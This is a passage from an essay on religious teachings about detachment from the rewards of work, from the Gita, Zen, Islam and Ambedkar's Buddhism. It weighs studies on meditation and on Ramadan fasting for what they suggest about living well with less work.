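Others can exploit a worker who gives up all claim to the fruits of her labour. Brian Victoria, a historian and Zen priest, documented how Japanese Zen leaders supported their country's wars and how companies later sent new recruits to Zen temples to learn obedience and endurance. Someone who accepts exclusion calmly may also be less likely to organise against it, as Thompson suspected of the Methodist weavers.

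The effect of telling people to work without thought of reward depends on who says it and to whom. Krishna says it to a prince, who will still have a palace if he wins, but a landowner who says it to a labourer keeps the labourer's share. Muslim tradition guards against this better than the *Gita* does. In a saying attributed to Muhammad, an employer must pay a worker before the worker's sweat has dried. Most jurists also defended workers in despised trades against ascetics who thought such trades degrading. According to the commentary that Setia translates, the disgrace lies in cheating and breaking promises, not in the job. Schumacher thought it "little short of criminal" to organise work so that it became meaningless or stultifying.

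In 1956, a few weeks before he died, Ambedkar became a Buddhist, and several hundred thousand of his followers converted with him. He did not think that all teaching about detachment served the powerful, and he wanted a religion that asked people to master their cravings without assigning them jobs by birth.

There is little research on whether such attitudes protect people, and most of it concerns meditation. In 2016 David Creswell and colleagues reported a trial in which 35 stressed, unemployed adults spent three days learning either mindfulness meditation or ordinary relaxation. Four months later the meditators had lower levels of a blood marker of inflammation. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small, and lower inflammation does not show that people can live well without work.

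Andrew Hafenbrack and Kathleen Vohs tested something closer to Krishna's advice in experiments published in 2018. People who had just meditated for about fifteen minutes felt less motivated to do a task than people who had not, but did it equally well. So it may be possible to want a result less and still do good work, at least for an hour.

The strongest evidence comes from Ramadan, the month in which Muslims fast from dawn to sunset. Ramadan moves through the seasons, so the length of the daily fast changes from year to year, and by more in countries far from the equator. Filipe Campante and David Yanagizawa-Drott used these differences in a 2015 study and found that when the fasts were longer, Muslims reported being happier and more satisfied with their lives, but the economies of Muslim countries grew more slowly. People appeared to care more about religion and less about work, even after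 Ramadan ended, and tiredness did not seem to be the main cause of the slowdown. Families and neighbours also fast together, so company may explain part of the gain in happiness. The lost output would matter much less in a country where machines did most of the producing.
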